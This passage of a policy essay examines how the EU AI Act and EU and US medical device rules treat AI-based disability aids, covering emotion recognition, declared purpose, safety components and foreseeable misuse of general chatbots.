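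### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or heart rate, so it doesn't apply to software that judges an email's tone from its words. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but classed as high-risk, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that involving a human does not by itself change that classification. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission's draft would also classify a smartwatch as high-risk if it detects feelings while tracking data such as heart rate.

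Strict rules seem reasonable given the doubts about whether faces reveal emotions at all. The rules would protect an autistic worker whose employer wanted a wristband to report the worker's emotions to a manager. It is less clear whether they would cover a wristband that reports only "stress", because the Act doesn't count bodily states such as pain and tiredness as emotions.

The same wording could apply to an aid that a disabled person chose. Suppose a blind employee asks smart glasses how a colleague is reacting in a meeting. The Act permits the answer "She is frowning", which only describes an expression, but "She is annoyed" infers an emotion. An autistic pupil who wore Superpower Glass in class would have a similar problem, because the glasses named emotions.

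The medical exception might cover the pupil if the maker sold the glasses as a therapy for autism. The exception fits the blind employee less well, because wanting to know what everyone else in the room can see is not a medical need. Makers would therefore have a reason to describe an ordinary accessibility aid as treatment. They could avoid the problem by having the glasses report only visible expressions, which would also be more honest about what a camera can detect. The user would have to work out what a frown meant, as sighted colleagues do.

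### When an aid becomes a medical device

Whether a product is legally a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products, including software, intended for diagnosing or treating disease, or for treating or compensating for a disability. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease or other condition, or to affect how the body works. Hearing aids are devices under both laws. For cognitive and autism tools, a change in how the maker words the intended purpose can change whether the tool counts as a device.

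| Product and declared use | Medical device? | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid, to compensate for hearing loss | Yes | High-risk if a failure of its AI could endanger someone |
| Calendar with reminders, for anyone | No | Not high-risk |
| The same calendar, to treat memory loss in dementia | Probably | High-risk if an outside body must assess it |
| App for practising conversation | Probably not | Not high-risk, unless it infers emotions from faces or voices |
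| The same app, to treat autism | Probably | High-risk if an outside body must assess it |

The evidence a device needs depends on its risk. In the EU, every device requires a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing studies. Makers of most devices in the lowest class can certify the devices themselves. An outside body assesses the higher classes, which include hearing aids and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. In the US, the maker of a moderate-risk device often has to show only that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which may not take a clinical trial. A new kind of device needs more evidence. The US exempts many conventional hearing aids from review before sale, but they must still meet technical requirements.

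None of this guarantees testing for the errors that matter most to disabled users. For example, a neural hearing aid could meet the US requirements without anyone checking whether its wearers can still hear a smoke alarm.

The AI Act could raise that question in Europe. Under the European Commission's draft, AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component and the product requires an outside assessment. The 2026 amendment clarifies that software that only assists the user has no safety function. Such software can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, and the Commission counts wrong outputs as failures if the danger is more than theoretical. A filter that makes a smoke alarm much quieter might meet this test. The maker would need to measure how well wearers hear alarms to know which rules apply.

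The condition about outside assessment can produce odd results. Software that stops a smart wheelchair before it hits something clearly has a safety function, but the Commission's conditions would leave it outside the high-risk category if the chair belongs to the lowest class of medical device, which its maker can certify alone. The AI Act bases this classification on older product rules, and the people who wrote those rules may have had in mind a chair that only its user could steer.

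### Uses that nobody declared

A tool's declared purpose binds its maker, but people can still use the tool for other things. Some participants in the Maryland study asked Be My AI where things were or which way to turn, although its terms rule out using it as a mobility aid. Under the AI Act, this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which makers of high-risk systems must plan for. A photo describer is not normally high-risk, so its maker has no such duty under the Act, even if many users ask it for directions.

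Medical device rules are even less likely to cover general assistants, because the companies that offer them normally declare no medical purpose. Without one, the rules don't apply, even if a man with dementia asks a chatbot every morning which tablets to take. A small company that built a reminder tool for people like him, tested it and advertised it as a treatment for memory loss would probably have to meet those rules and report serious injuries to the authorities. Harm from the chatbot might never appear in any device record, which would make the less tested product look safer.

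The European Commission's draft discourages makers from describing their products vaguely, since a system presented as suitable for everything may count as high-risk. But this works only for uses on the AI Act's list, which does not include reading a medicine label or describing a road crossing to a blind pedestrian. The Commission also explains that an organisation can take on a maker's duties if it gives a system a new, high-risk purpose. A school that turned a general chatbot into a tool for grading pupils could take on these duties. A disabled person using the chatbot privately would not, and it would be perverse to make them responsible for its safety.

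There are good reasons for the law to focus on a product's intended purpose. A maker can't test a product for every use people will find, and a regulator needs a stated purpose to test it against. Disabled people also benefit from adapting ordinary technology. If companies were liable for every improvised use, their cheapest response would be to block those uses, for example by stopping their products from reading any label that mentions a dose. A blind person with no better tool could then no longer take a risk they understood and accepted.

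Lawmakers could instead attach a few lighter duties to uses a company knows about. If a company knew from its records that many people relied on its assistant to read medicine labels, it would have to measure and publish the error rate for that task and give warnings that screen readers can read. It wouldn't need to get the assistant approved as a medical device. These duties should depend on the number of people who rely on the assistant this way, not their share of all users. For a chatbot with 500 million users, 0.1% would be 500,000 people, probably more than most specialised apps will ever have. However, the company would have to find out who these people were, and some would rather not tell a technology company that they are disabled.
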